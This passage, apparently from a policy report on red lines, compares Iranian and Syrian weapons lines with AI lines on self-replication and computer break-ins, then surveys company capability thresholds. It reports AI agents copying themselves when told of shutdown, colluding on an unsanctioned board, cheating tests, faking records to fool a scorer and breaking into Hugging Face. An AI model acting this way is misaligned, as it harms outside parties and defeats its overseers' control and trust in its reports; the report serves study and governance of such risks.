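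Even so, no army is openly equipped with blinding lasers three decades later. This is surely partly because armies have other ways to disable an enemy and can still use dazzlers for some of the same jobs. The case shows that governments can act before there are many victims, but it is only weak evidence that they would do so for an AI capability expected to bring a large military or commercial advantage.

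## Iran's uranium enrichment and Syria's chemical weapons: an early line and a late one

In August 2012, President Barack Obama drew a red line against the Syrian government's use of chemical weapons, which kill people as soon as they are used. The next month, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew one at a stage well before the harm he feared, warning Iran not to accumulate a certain amount of enriched uranium, which would hurt nobody unless it was made into a bomb.

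### Breakout time

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind of atom that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Engineers enrich it by turning it into a gas and spinning it in centrifuges, which gradually separate the uranium-235 from slightly heavier atoms. Power stations usually run on fuel enriched to less than 5%, some research reactors use 20%, and nuclear weapons typically use about 90%.

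These percentages are misleading about how much work remains. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove 800 of the other atoms to reach 3.5%, another 165 to reach 20%, and only 27 more to reach roughly 90%. In *Did Obama best Bibi's red line?*, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (2013) puts uranium at 20% about nine-tenths of the way to a bomb.

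Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, roughly 25 kilograms. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*, it depends on how much enriched uranium the state already has, how enriched that uranium is, and how much its centrifuges can process. Inspectors with access to the plants can measure all three.

The US Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) describes breakout time as a proxy for the ability to make nuclear weapons. Breakout time leaves out the work of turning enriched uranium gas into metal and building a device around it, and it covers only the plants a state has declared. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the use of secret plants "sneak out", and in Bateman and Acton (2026), *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes*, he says he worries much more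 about sneak out than breakout.

### Netanyahu's line

On 27 September 2012, Netanyahu showed the UN General Assembly a cartoon of a bomb and drew a red line across it with a marker pen. He put the line "before Iran completes the second stage of nuclear enrichment" (Netanyahu, 2012, *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York*). He meant before Iran had enough uranium enriched to 20% to make one bomb by enriching it further. He expected Iran to reach that point by the following summer if it continued at the same rate.

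Netanyahu chose enrichment because it requires large industrial plants that other countries can see and bomb. Iran could build a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom, and other countries might not find it. This was a sensible reason for an early line, but even the plants were not always visible. In the same speech, he recalled that intelligence agencies had missed one under a mountain for more than two years.

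He gave no figure in kilograms, so others worked one out. Carnegie Endowment (2013) mentions unconfirmed reports of 240 kilograms, but says about 200 might be enough if Iran arranged its centrifuges differently. *Understanding the Current State of the Iranian Nuclear Challenge* (2013), from the Israeli think tank JCFA, puts the amount at 225 kilograms, and Allison used 250.

Iran stayed under all of these figures, though not far under the lowest. It kept enriching uranium to 20% but converted much of the gas into an oxide for reactor fuel, which centrifuges can't enrich. The figures below come from inspectors' reports cited in *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (Davenport, Kimball and Thielmann, 2013) and in the newspaper Iran Times.

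| Report in 2013 | 20% uranium produced so far | Converted or assigned to conversion | Left as gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 280 kg | 113 kg | 167 kg |
| May | 324 kg | 142 kg | 182 kg |
| August | 373 kg | 187 kg | 186 kg |

Between May and August, Iran produced another 49 kilograms, but its stock of gas grew by only 4 kilograms. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear analyst, told Ynetnews that Iran did not want to provoke an Israeli attack. Iran said it needed the oxide to fuel a research reactor in Tehran, but Iran Times pointed out that the reactor already had its fuel. Iran also had sanctions and negotiations to consider, and the slowdown began in the second half of 2012, so some of it may predate the speech. A year after the speech, Netanyahu (2013) said in *PM Netanyahu addresses UN General Assembly* that Iran had been "very careful not to cross that line" but was preparing to race across it.

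### What staying under the line achieved

Iran's restraint gave diplomats more time. To use the oxide in a bomb, Iran would have had to turn it back into gas, which would have taken time and could have lost up to 60% of it. Inspectors would probably have noticed the conversion at a declared plant.

But the extra time may have been short. In April 2013 Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, said converting the uranium back would take less than a week, which implied that Iran had in effect already crossed the line. He later changed his estimate to one or two weeks. In *Reconverting Iran's U3O8 to UF6* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013), Hibbs estimated that Iran could process its entire inventory in a few weeks and would probably use a secret plant.

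The line was also incomplete, in the terms of Altman's theory of how states get around red lines, because it didn't cover the rest of Iran's programme. Between February and May 2013, Iran's stock of 3.5% uranium grew from 5,974 to 6,357 kilograms. The number of advanced centrifuges at Natanz, its largest enrichment plant, rose from 180 to 689, although they weren't enriching uranium yet. With enough centrifuges, Iran could make a bomb's worth of material quickly without first building up a large stock at 20%.

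In November 2013 Iran agreed to an interim deal that would eliminate all its 20% enriched uranium. Allison argued that Netanyahu should have welcomed this by his own measure, but Netanyahu called the deal a "historic mistake". He had already dismissed 20% enrichment as no longer important, according to Iran Times' *Iran stops and doesn’t stop 20% enrichment* (2013). Iran's growing number of centrifuges gave him a reasonable case for changing the measure. But if a government stays within a limit and then learns that the limit no longer counts, it has less reason to respect the next one.

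### How the 2015 deal turned a year into limits

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement, known as the JCPOA, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. American negotiators had started from the breakout time they wanted, at least a year, so that other governments could detect an attempt and respond before Iran had the material for a bomb. Breakout time was then two to three months, and without a deal it could eventually have fallen to a few days, according to NTI's *Visualizing Centrifuge Limits Under Iran Deal*.

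The agreement limited all the main quantities that determine breakout time:

- Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%.
- It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of that uranium, measured as gas.
- It could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, about half the number it had been using.

These figures come from the Congressional Research Service and the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021). A rough calculation shows why the limits worked together. The permitted gas contained about 200 kilograms of uranium, including a little over 7 kilograms of uranium-235, and a bomb needs about three times that much uranium-235. Iran would therefore have had to get most of it by enriching natural uranium with a small number of slow centrifuges. If the deal had limited only the stockpile, Iran could have compensated by adding centrifuges, as it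 was starting to do in 2013.

The one-year estimate assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although American officials thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. The agreement therefore gave inspectors wider access and let them monitor centrifuge parts, which made it harder to equip a secret plant. American intelligence also estimated that Iran would need about a year to finish designing and building the weapon itself. Iran could do this while enriching the uranium, so the total was still about a year.

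The lead time was temporary because limits were due to start expiring in January 2026. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by the deal's thirteenth year. Supporters could argue that the deal provided a decade in which relations might improve, while critics could see it as a delay that left Iran with a legal route to a much larger programme.

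### After the American withdrawal

In May 2018 President Donald Trump announced that the United States was leaving the agreement, although Iran was complying with it. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. Breakout time fell to three or four months by December 2020, and in March 2022 an American official put it at as little as one week. American officials thought breakout would take less than a year even if Iran returned to the agreed limits, because its engineers had learned to run better centrifuges, knowledge that limits on equipment and material couldn't remove.

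By early 2025 breakout time was close to zero, so it no longer served as a warning. The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* says that Iran had been in this position for more than a year, with no evidence that it had decided to build a weapon. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants regularly and would probably have seen a rush to produce weapons-grade material there. A government relying on breakout time alone could not tell whether Iran wanted a bomb or only the ability to build one.

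Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined in. Over 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the two governments thought Iran was getting too close to a weapon, while the UN's nuclear inspectors, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), had no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme. If Iran's leaders never meant to build a bomb, the strikes responded to a false alarm. If they were waiting for a good moment to build one, a later line might have triggered a response too late. The public evidence favours the first reading for June 2025, but it can't show what Iran would have done a year later.

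The strikes also made the programme much harder to verify. Before them, the IAEA could estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. They have not checked it since June 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). They had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

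The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Nuclear sites were again among the targets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In a memorandum with the United States that June, Iran repeated that it would not develop nuclear weapons. Acton estimated the same month that Iran could build one in less than a year if nobody interfered, and put the chance of an Iranian bomb within three years at 50%.

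In October US Vice President JD Vance said that Iran must make a "meaningful" reduction in its enrichment capacity to end the war. Murphy noted that it was unclear what Vance meant. A limit of 300 kilograms is clearer. In November Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss inspections while under military threat.

On 5 December the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the United States knew where the uranium was, according to i24NEWS's *CIA chief* (2026). He may be right, but other governments can't check a claim based on secret intelligence, and they have reason to want to check it after the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

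### Obama's line and the smaller attacks

Obama announced his red line on Syria's chemical weapons on 20 August 2012, in answer to a reporter's question. He said it would be crossed if the United States saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would change his calculus. He did not say how many weapons would have to be moved or used, or how he would respond.

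Part of the line was fairly early because it covered chemical weapons "moving around". In late 2012 American officials saw signs that Syrian forces were preparing chemical weapons for use. Obama issued another public warning, other governments passed on private ones, and the preparations apparently stopped. This may be the best evidence that the line influenced Syria, although nobody outside the Syrian government knows whether it had decided to attack.

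Reports of small attacks followed. In March 2013 a suspected nerve agent killed about two dozen people in Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, including Syrian soldiers, and each side blamed the other. In April the White House told Congress that American intelligence agencies believed, with "varying degrees of confidence", that Syria's government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. The White House wanted stronger proof, partly because it could not establish who had handled the samples.

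By June the White House had high confidence in that conclusion and estimated that chemical attacks had killed 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising the rebels more support. If Syrian commanders were testing how much they could get away with, they learned that a small attack would not bring American air strikes. Obama's phrase "a whole bunch" arguably allowed such attacks, since each used only a small quantity of chemicals.

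### Ghouta and the removal of the declared weapons

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs outside Damascus. The American government counted 1,429 deaths, Britain estimated at least 350, and France counted at least 281 from videos. Hospitals supported by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières reported 355. Even the lowest count was large enough to show that someone had crossed Obama's line.

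UN inspectors were already in Damascus to investigate the earlier reports. They confirmed that the attackers had used sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to name a culprit. Syria and Russia blamed the rebels. The United States, Britain, France and Human Rights Watch blamed Syria's government, citing the type of rockets and where they appeared to have come from.

American intelligence had collected signs of preparations during the three days before the attack, but analysts recognised them only afterwards. Even a red line against preparing an attack would therefore have worked only if analysts had interpreted the evidence within days.

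Obama prepared to strike. On 29 August the British parliament voted against taking part, and two days later Obama said he would ask Congress for permission, which he seemed unlikely to get. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and the United States and Russia agreed on a plan on 14 September. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of them left the country in June 2014, without an American strike.

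### Did the line fail?

People who think the red line failed argue that Obama's threat did not prevent the Ghouta attack and that he didn't carry it out afterwards. Syria's government also kept using chemical weapons. International investigators later blamed it for several chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 that killed about 90 people. Sarin should no longer have existed in Syria, so the government had either hidden some or made more. Chlorine has so many ordinary uses that Syria did not have to declare it, although using it as a weapon is illegal.

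Defenders of the outcome argue that bombing would have destroyed much less than 1,300 tonnes, since attacking chemical stores risks spreading the poison. Obama later said he was proud of his decision. Events under his successor give the defenders some support. After the Khan Shaykhun attack, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. A year later a chlorine attack on Douma killed 43 people, and investigators again blamed the government. A similar strike in 2013 might not have stopped the attacks either.

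Both readings are partly right. The line failed to deter the deadly attack on Ghouta, but the threat of force that followed probably helped remove most of the weapons, which must have prevented some later deaths. After rebels overthrew the government in December 2024, inspectors gained a chance to search more than 100 suspected sites for what it had hidden.

### The two lines compared

| Criterion | Netanyahu's line | Obama's line |
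|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Fairly good: a measurable amount, though estimates ran from 200 to 250 kg | Poor for small attacks, good for an attack the size of Ghouta |
| Verifiability | Good at declared plants while inspectors had access | Mixed: sarin leaves traces, but proving who used it is harder |
| Universal agreement | Low: Iran claimed a right to enrich, and Obama's own limit for Iran was a nuclear weapon | High on the ban itself, much lower on using force to uphold it |
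| Universal application | No: it bound only Iran | Partly: the norm binds everyone, but the threat concerned Syria |
| Timing | Early: weeks or months before Iran could have the material, and longer before a usable weapon | Late: people died when an army crossed it, though moving weapons was an earlier trigger |

Obama's line had a much stronger moral basis than Netanyahu's. Almost every state had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention by 2012, while many countries enrich uranium and Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. But Syria crossed Obama's line, and Iran kept within Netanyahu's.

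That doesn't prove early lines work better. Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, so Iran had good reason to expect an attack, while Obama was visibly reluctant to enter another war. Iran also gave up less by obeying, since it could keep enriching as long as it converted some of the product. Syria's government was fighting for survival and may have thought chemical weapons would help it keep the capital.

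The two cases show that early and late lines have different drawbacks. People can argue for years about whether violating an early line would mean anything, and they may go to war over a weapon that nobody had decided to build. The meaning of a large violation is obvious when the line is late, but by then people have already been killed.

### How uranium differs from an AI capability

Inspectors with access to uranium can weigh the cylinders and take tiny samples to measure how enriched it is. Acton explains that they can then say very precisely how much a country has. Unlike uranium, an AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

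Physicists also know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs. The estimates for Netanyahu's line differed by only about a quarter, even though nobody knew exactly how Iran would arrange its centrifuges. Nobody knows how much virology knowledge or hacking skill would be enough for a catastrophe, and the amount would change as defences improved. Uranium enriched to 60% also has very few civilian uses, so its presence is suspicious in itself, unlike a model's skill at biology.

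Finally, the steps from uranium to a bomb are known, because several countries have taken them. A state has to enrich uranium gas to about 90%, turn it into metal, shape the metal and surround it with precisely timed explosives. Analysts can estimate how long each step takes, such as one to three weeks for making the metal and several months for building a crude device. The negotiators of 2015 could therefore calculate which limits would give them a year. Nobody can yet do the same for an AI model's test score, because researchers don't know which steps lead from the score to serious harm or how long they would take.

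## Self-replication and computer break-ins: two AI lines tested by events

In December 2024 researchers announced that AI systems had crossed an early red line by copying themselves. In July 2026 AI agents crossed a much later one by breaking into another company's computers. The announcement started an argument over definitions and led to almost no action. Nobody disputed the break-in, and it led to a lawsuit and the prospect of a European investigation, but only after the damage had been done.

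### The Fudan studies

People might be unable to shut down an AI system if copies of it were running on computers they didn't know about. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes tests at Fudan University in Shanghai of whether AI models could copy themselves yet. The researchers chose Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, whose weights anyone can download, because a system needs its own weights to make a full copy of itself.

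The researchers connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself and did not intervene. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine, and neither ever refused. In one failed trial, the system identified a possible conflict between two programs and shut down its own model.

A trial succeeded if it produced a second working system that had the same functions as the original and could keep running without it. A system that succeeds in five of ten trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. This uncertainty hardly matters for a capability line, because one clear success shows that the ability exists.

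The group's follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), covered 32 models with ten trials each. This time the system had to log in to a separate virtual computer, using details the researchers supplied, and install missing software there. Eleven models succeeded at least once, and the best succeeded in seven of its ten trials. One model small enough to run on a personal computer succeeded in three.

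The researchers think some models may have had this ability by June 2024. If so, those models were available to download for about six months before anyone announced that they had crossed a red line.

### An argument about what counts

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported more reassuring results from testing some of their own models on parts of the task, few of which the models could do. Pan and colleagues replied that the companies had probably not drawn out their models' full abilities and had published too little about their methods for anyone to check.

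In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which splits replication into four abilities: obtaining resources such as computing power, getting a model's weights, setting up a copy on a new computer, and keeping it running. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The institute nevertheless concluded that current models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, although they were improving quickly. The models struggled to pass the identity checks needed to rent computers and to set up copies that would last.

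High scores on separate tasks can also overstate a model's ability to complete the whole process. A model that succeeded 80% of the time at each of four independent stages would complete all four only about 41% of the time.

The Fudan researchers and the British institute agreed on most of the facts. Nothing in RepliBench contradicts the finding that Llama could start a copy of itself when someone gave it a computer. But the institute also counted finding a computer and staying on it as parts of self-replication, and the Fudan team had either made those steps easy or left them out. Llama's success therefore doesn't show that it could find a computer and stay on it without help.

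In September 2025, *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) introduced a third definition, which required copies to persist and to work in different computing environments. The paper found that models still faced significant obstacles.

### Copying and breaking in together

By May 2026, models could take over a computer to run on, at least under easy conditions. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a server and set up a working copy of themselves there. One fairly small open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. In another experiment, the researchers gave it a single instruction on a computer in Canada, and it copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland and then on to India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

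The leading companies' models improved quickly. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. But the researchers didn't have these models' weights, so the models installed a copy of a Qwen model instead. Doing so takes most of the skill needed for self-replication, but it doesn't meet Fudan's definition, which requires the copy to have the same functions as the original.

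The targets were also deliberately easy. Each had one known type of weakness and no further defences, and nobody tried to remove the copies.

| Study | What the system had to do | What researchers supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Start a separate, working copy | A computer and an instruction to copy | 5 and 9 of 10 trials |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Do the same on another virtual computer | Login details and an instruction | 11 of 32 models succeeded at least once |
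| RepliBench, 2025 | Complete individual steps, including obtaining computers and staying on them | A separate exercise for each step | Best model likely to succeed within ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Break into a computer and start a working copy there | An easy target and an instruction | Up to 33% for models copying themselves |

A person had asked for the copy in all the trials behind these success rates. The Beijing scientists' red line covers copying without explicit human approval and assistance, so someone could argue that the systems showed they could copy themselves but did not cross the line. There is some evidence that models will also copy themselves unasked. In an extra scenario in Fudan's second study, a system working on an unrelated job learned that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself. Air and colleagues cite another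 experiment in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had the means and a job put them under pressure.

### What the announcement changed

In both papers, the Fudan researchers called for international action. No government is known to have restricted a model because of their results. Nobody could have recalled the two models from the first study, because people had already downloaded the weights. In March 2025 the World Economic Forum's council still listed self-replication among its possible red lines, and the Global Call's organisers did the same that September.

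Meanwhile, AI companies were giving self-replication less weight. Anthropic's policy had required stricter safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. In October 2024, two months before the Fudan announcement, the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and in 2026 it dropped replication from that set of thresholds, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI moved replication to a category for further research, so a model's ability to replicate no longer delays its release.

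These changes are defensible. A system that can copy itself only onto a computer someone has prepared for it is not very dangerous, and two years after the announcement no serious harm from a self-copying model is publicly known. But the companies relaxed the line while models were getting much better at the harder version of the task. If self-replication does turn out to matter, almost nobody will have used the long lead time the announcement provided.

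### The break-in at Hugging Face

The World Economic Forum council's list also includes a ban on AI systems breaking into computers. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. Two models took part in the attack. The main one was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol.

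METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

The agents were trying to pass their test. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers. But they expected an automated scorer to check how they had found the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI says more simply that they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched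 on the check the agents expected, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. Those that joined did so mostly because they thought it would help the other agents. At least one stayed out because it judged the activity malicious. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

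METR found faked records of what an agent had done in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the examples were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer rather than people. METR could not rule out that it had missed better fakes.

### How people found out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company had detected and stopped an attack by AI agents but did not know which model the agents used. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company used an open-weight model instead.

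The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July an alert pointed OpenAI to agents inside its own research systems. The following day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

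OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had seen several earlier signs:

- In late May a team noticed an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents communicating during an earlier run of the same test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of a shared software service, and took it offline.

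Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded earlier to some of these signs. Staff had to decide for themselves how serious the behaviour was, and they might have stopped the tests in June if a written rule had required it.

After the attack, anyone could tell that the agents had crossed the line, because they had entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. The line was less clear inside the test, because OpenAI had told the models to hack, though KQED points out that OpenAI had not told them to leave the test or attack another company. Applying a ban on unauthorised break-ins requires knowing who gave permission for what, and a program monitoring an agent may not have that information.

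### What outsiders could check

METR's account is the best independent evidence about the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI controlled what the investigators could see. Three investigators spent six days at the company. They could study events only from 26 June to 13 July, so they could not examine the messages from May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They also could not run the prototype behind most of the activity. There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI to read it, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

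OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators said that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admitted that they had considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future when making some editorial decisions. One reader in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that nobody in another industry would call such a report independent, and that the law should force AI companies to let investigators in after serious incidents. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back to see more data.

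OpenAI was more open than it had to be, but outsiders can't reliably verify compliance with a red line if the company under investigation chooses the dates and the questions.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed, published a brief on the attack in September. According to the panel's own summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the attack combined three ingredients of a loss of control that researchers had long warned about: the agents had a goal their developers hadn't intended, they were able to pursue it, and their surroundings didn't stop them. The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own.

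The panel's first explanation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern is that current training may lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the experts doubt today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, went further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

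### Who had been bound by the line

Almost everyone agrees that breaking into someone else's computers is wrong, but it is unclear whether any rule made OpenAI answerable for what its agents did. Laws against hacking mostly punish people who break in intentionally, and OpenAI did not intend the break-in. California's 2025 law on advanced AI treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and the attack caused neither.

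In August the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI about the attack. California sued on 16 November, using much older kinds of law. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, which would violate the state's rules on unfair business practices, and of creating a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights a community shares. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own record of the signs in May and June partly supports his view, although the agents used a previously unknown weakness in July.

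Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. Even if a court counted each of the 700 agents as a separate violation by both, the total would be $3.5 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The state also wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could matter more than the fines.

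The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California was singling out the company over a problem every major AI developer had identified. The problem does extend beyond OpenAI. During the summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report. This is a good reason for a red line to bind every developer, but it does little to excuse any one of them.

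### The exemption for testing

The European Commission sent both companies requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the case as the first test of how far the EU's rules reach. On 6 December, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

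*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that its agents were in a laboratory test. The Commission could answer that the test moved into the real world when the agents entered another company's systems. If the exemption is read broadly, a prototype that a company never intends to sell might stay outside the Act however much damage it did.

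A US bill has a similar gap. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face attack as a reason. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that developers would have to report a loss of control only if it happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft dates from 13 July, before anyone had connected the attack to a test.

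Exemptions for testing make sense because developers have to provoke dangerous behaviour to learn what a model can do, and they would test less if every bad result were an offence. This justifies exempting what happens inside a test, but not what happens to outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

### Two kinds of failure

| Criterion | Self-replication | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|
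| Clarity | Weaker than it looked: researchers mostly agreed on the facts but not on what counts | Good after the event, less so inside a test of hacking |
| Verifiability | Good for open-weight models, poor for models whose weights only the developer has | Mixed: the victim noticed quickly, but the explanation depended on OpenAI's records |
| Universal agreement | Wide in public statements, though two leading companies have downgraded the threshold | Very wide, though intelligence agencies break into computers too |
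| Universal application | Low: no binding international rule, and company policies differ | Unclear: existing laws may exempt tests or require human intent |
| Timing | Early: no publicly known serious harm two years after the announcement | Late: the crossing was itself the harm, though OpenAI had seen signs about six weeks earlier |

Self-replication seemed one of the clearest candidates for a red line, but the Fudan studies show that people can watch an AI system copy itself and still disagree about whether it matters. A better definition would help, for example by stating whether the system must find its own computer and how long the copy must survive. But a stricter definition also puts the line at a later point, when the system is closer to being one that people can't shut down.

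The two abilities are more dangerous together. OpenAI could stop the agents in July because they depended on models running on its computers, and by 25 July it had shut down all use of the prototype. If the agents had been able to install copies of their model on the machines they broke into, OpenAI would have had to find and disable every copy.

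## AI companies' graded capability thresholds

AI companies' safety policies set several capability thresholds, each with its own response, so they don't have to choose between a single early red line and a single late one. A model that passes a low threshold might need better protection against theft, while one that passes a high threshold might not be released. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these policies.

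### Three frameworks in late 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even while developing the model.

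In biology, a model at the High threshold could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model at the Critical threshold could help an expert create a new one as dangerous as the worst known agents, or could do all the laboratory work without human help.

The current text is version 2, from April 2025. Version 1 also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI removed because they had played no part in its decisions. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach. It announced a revision in August but has apparently not published one yet.

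Anthropic's policy used to work in a similar way. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds or if stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, were in place. A rewrite in February 2026 separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and relies more on disclosure, through a roadmap of safety goals and through risk reports that outsiders can review.

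Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without extra protections. Version 3.1, from April, added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the changes an improvement but finds that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability.

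### OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves AI

Like Karnofsky, OpenAI worries that AI research done by AI could create dangers faster than people could control them. Reaching its High threshold would be an early sign of this, and either of two indicators would meet its Critical threshold.

| Threshold | What has to happen | Required response | Timing | Measurability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security | Early | Poor: few people still work as they did in 2024 |
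| Critical, leading indicator | An AI agent is better than humans at the job of a research scientist | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Late | Poor: no stated test of "better" |
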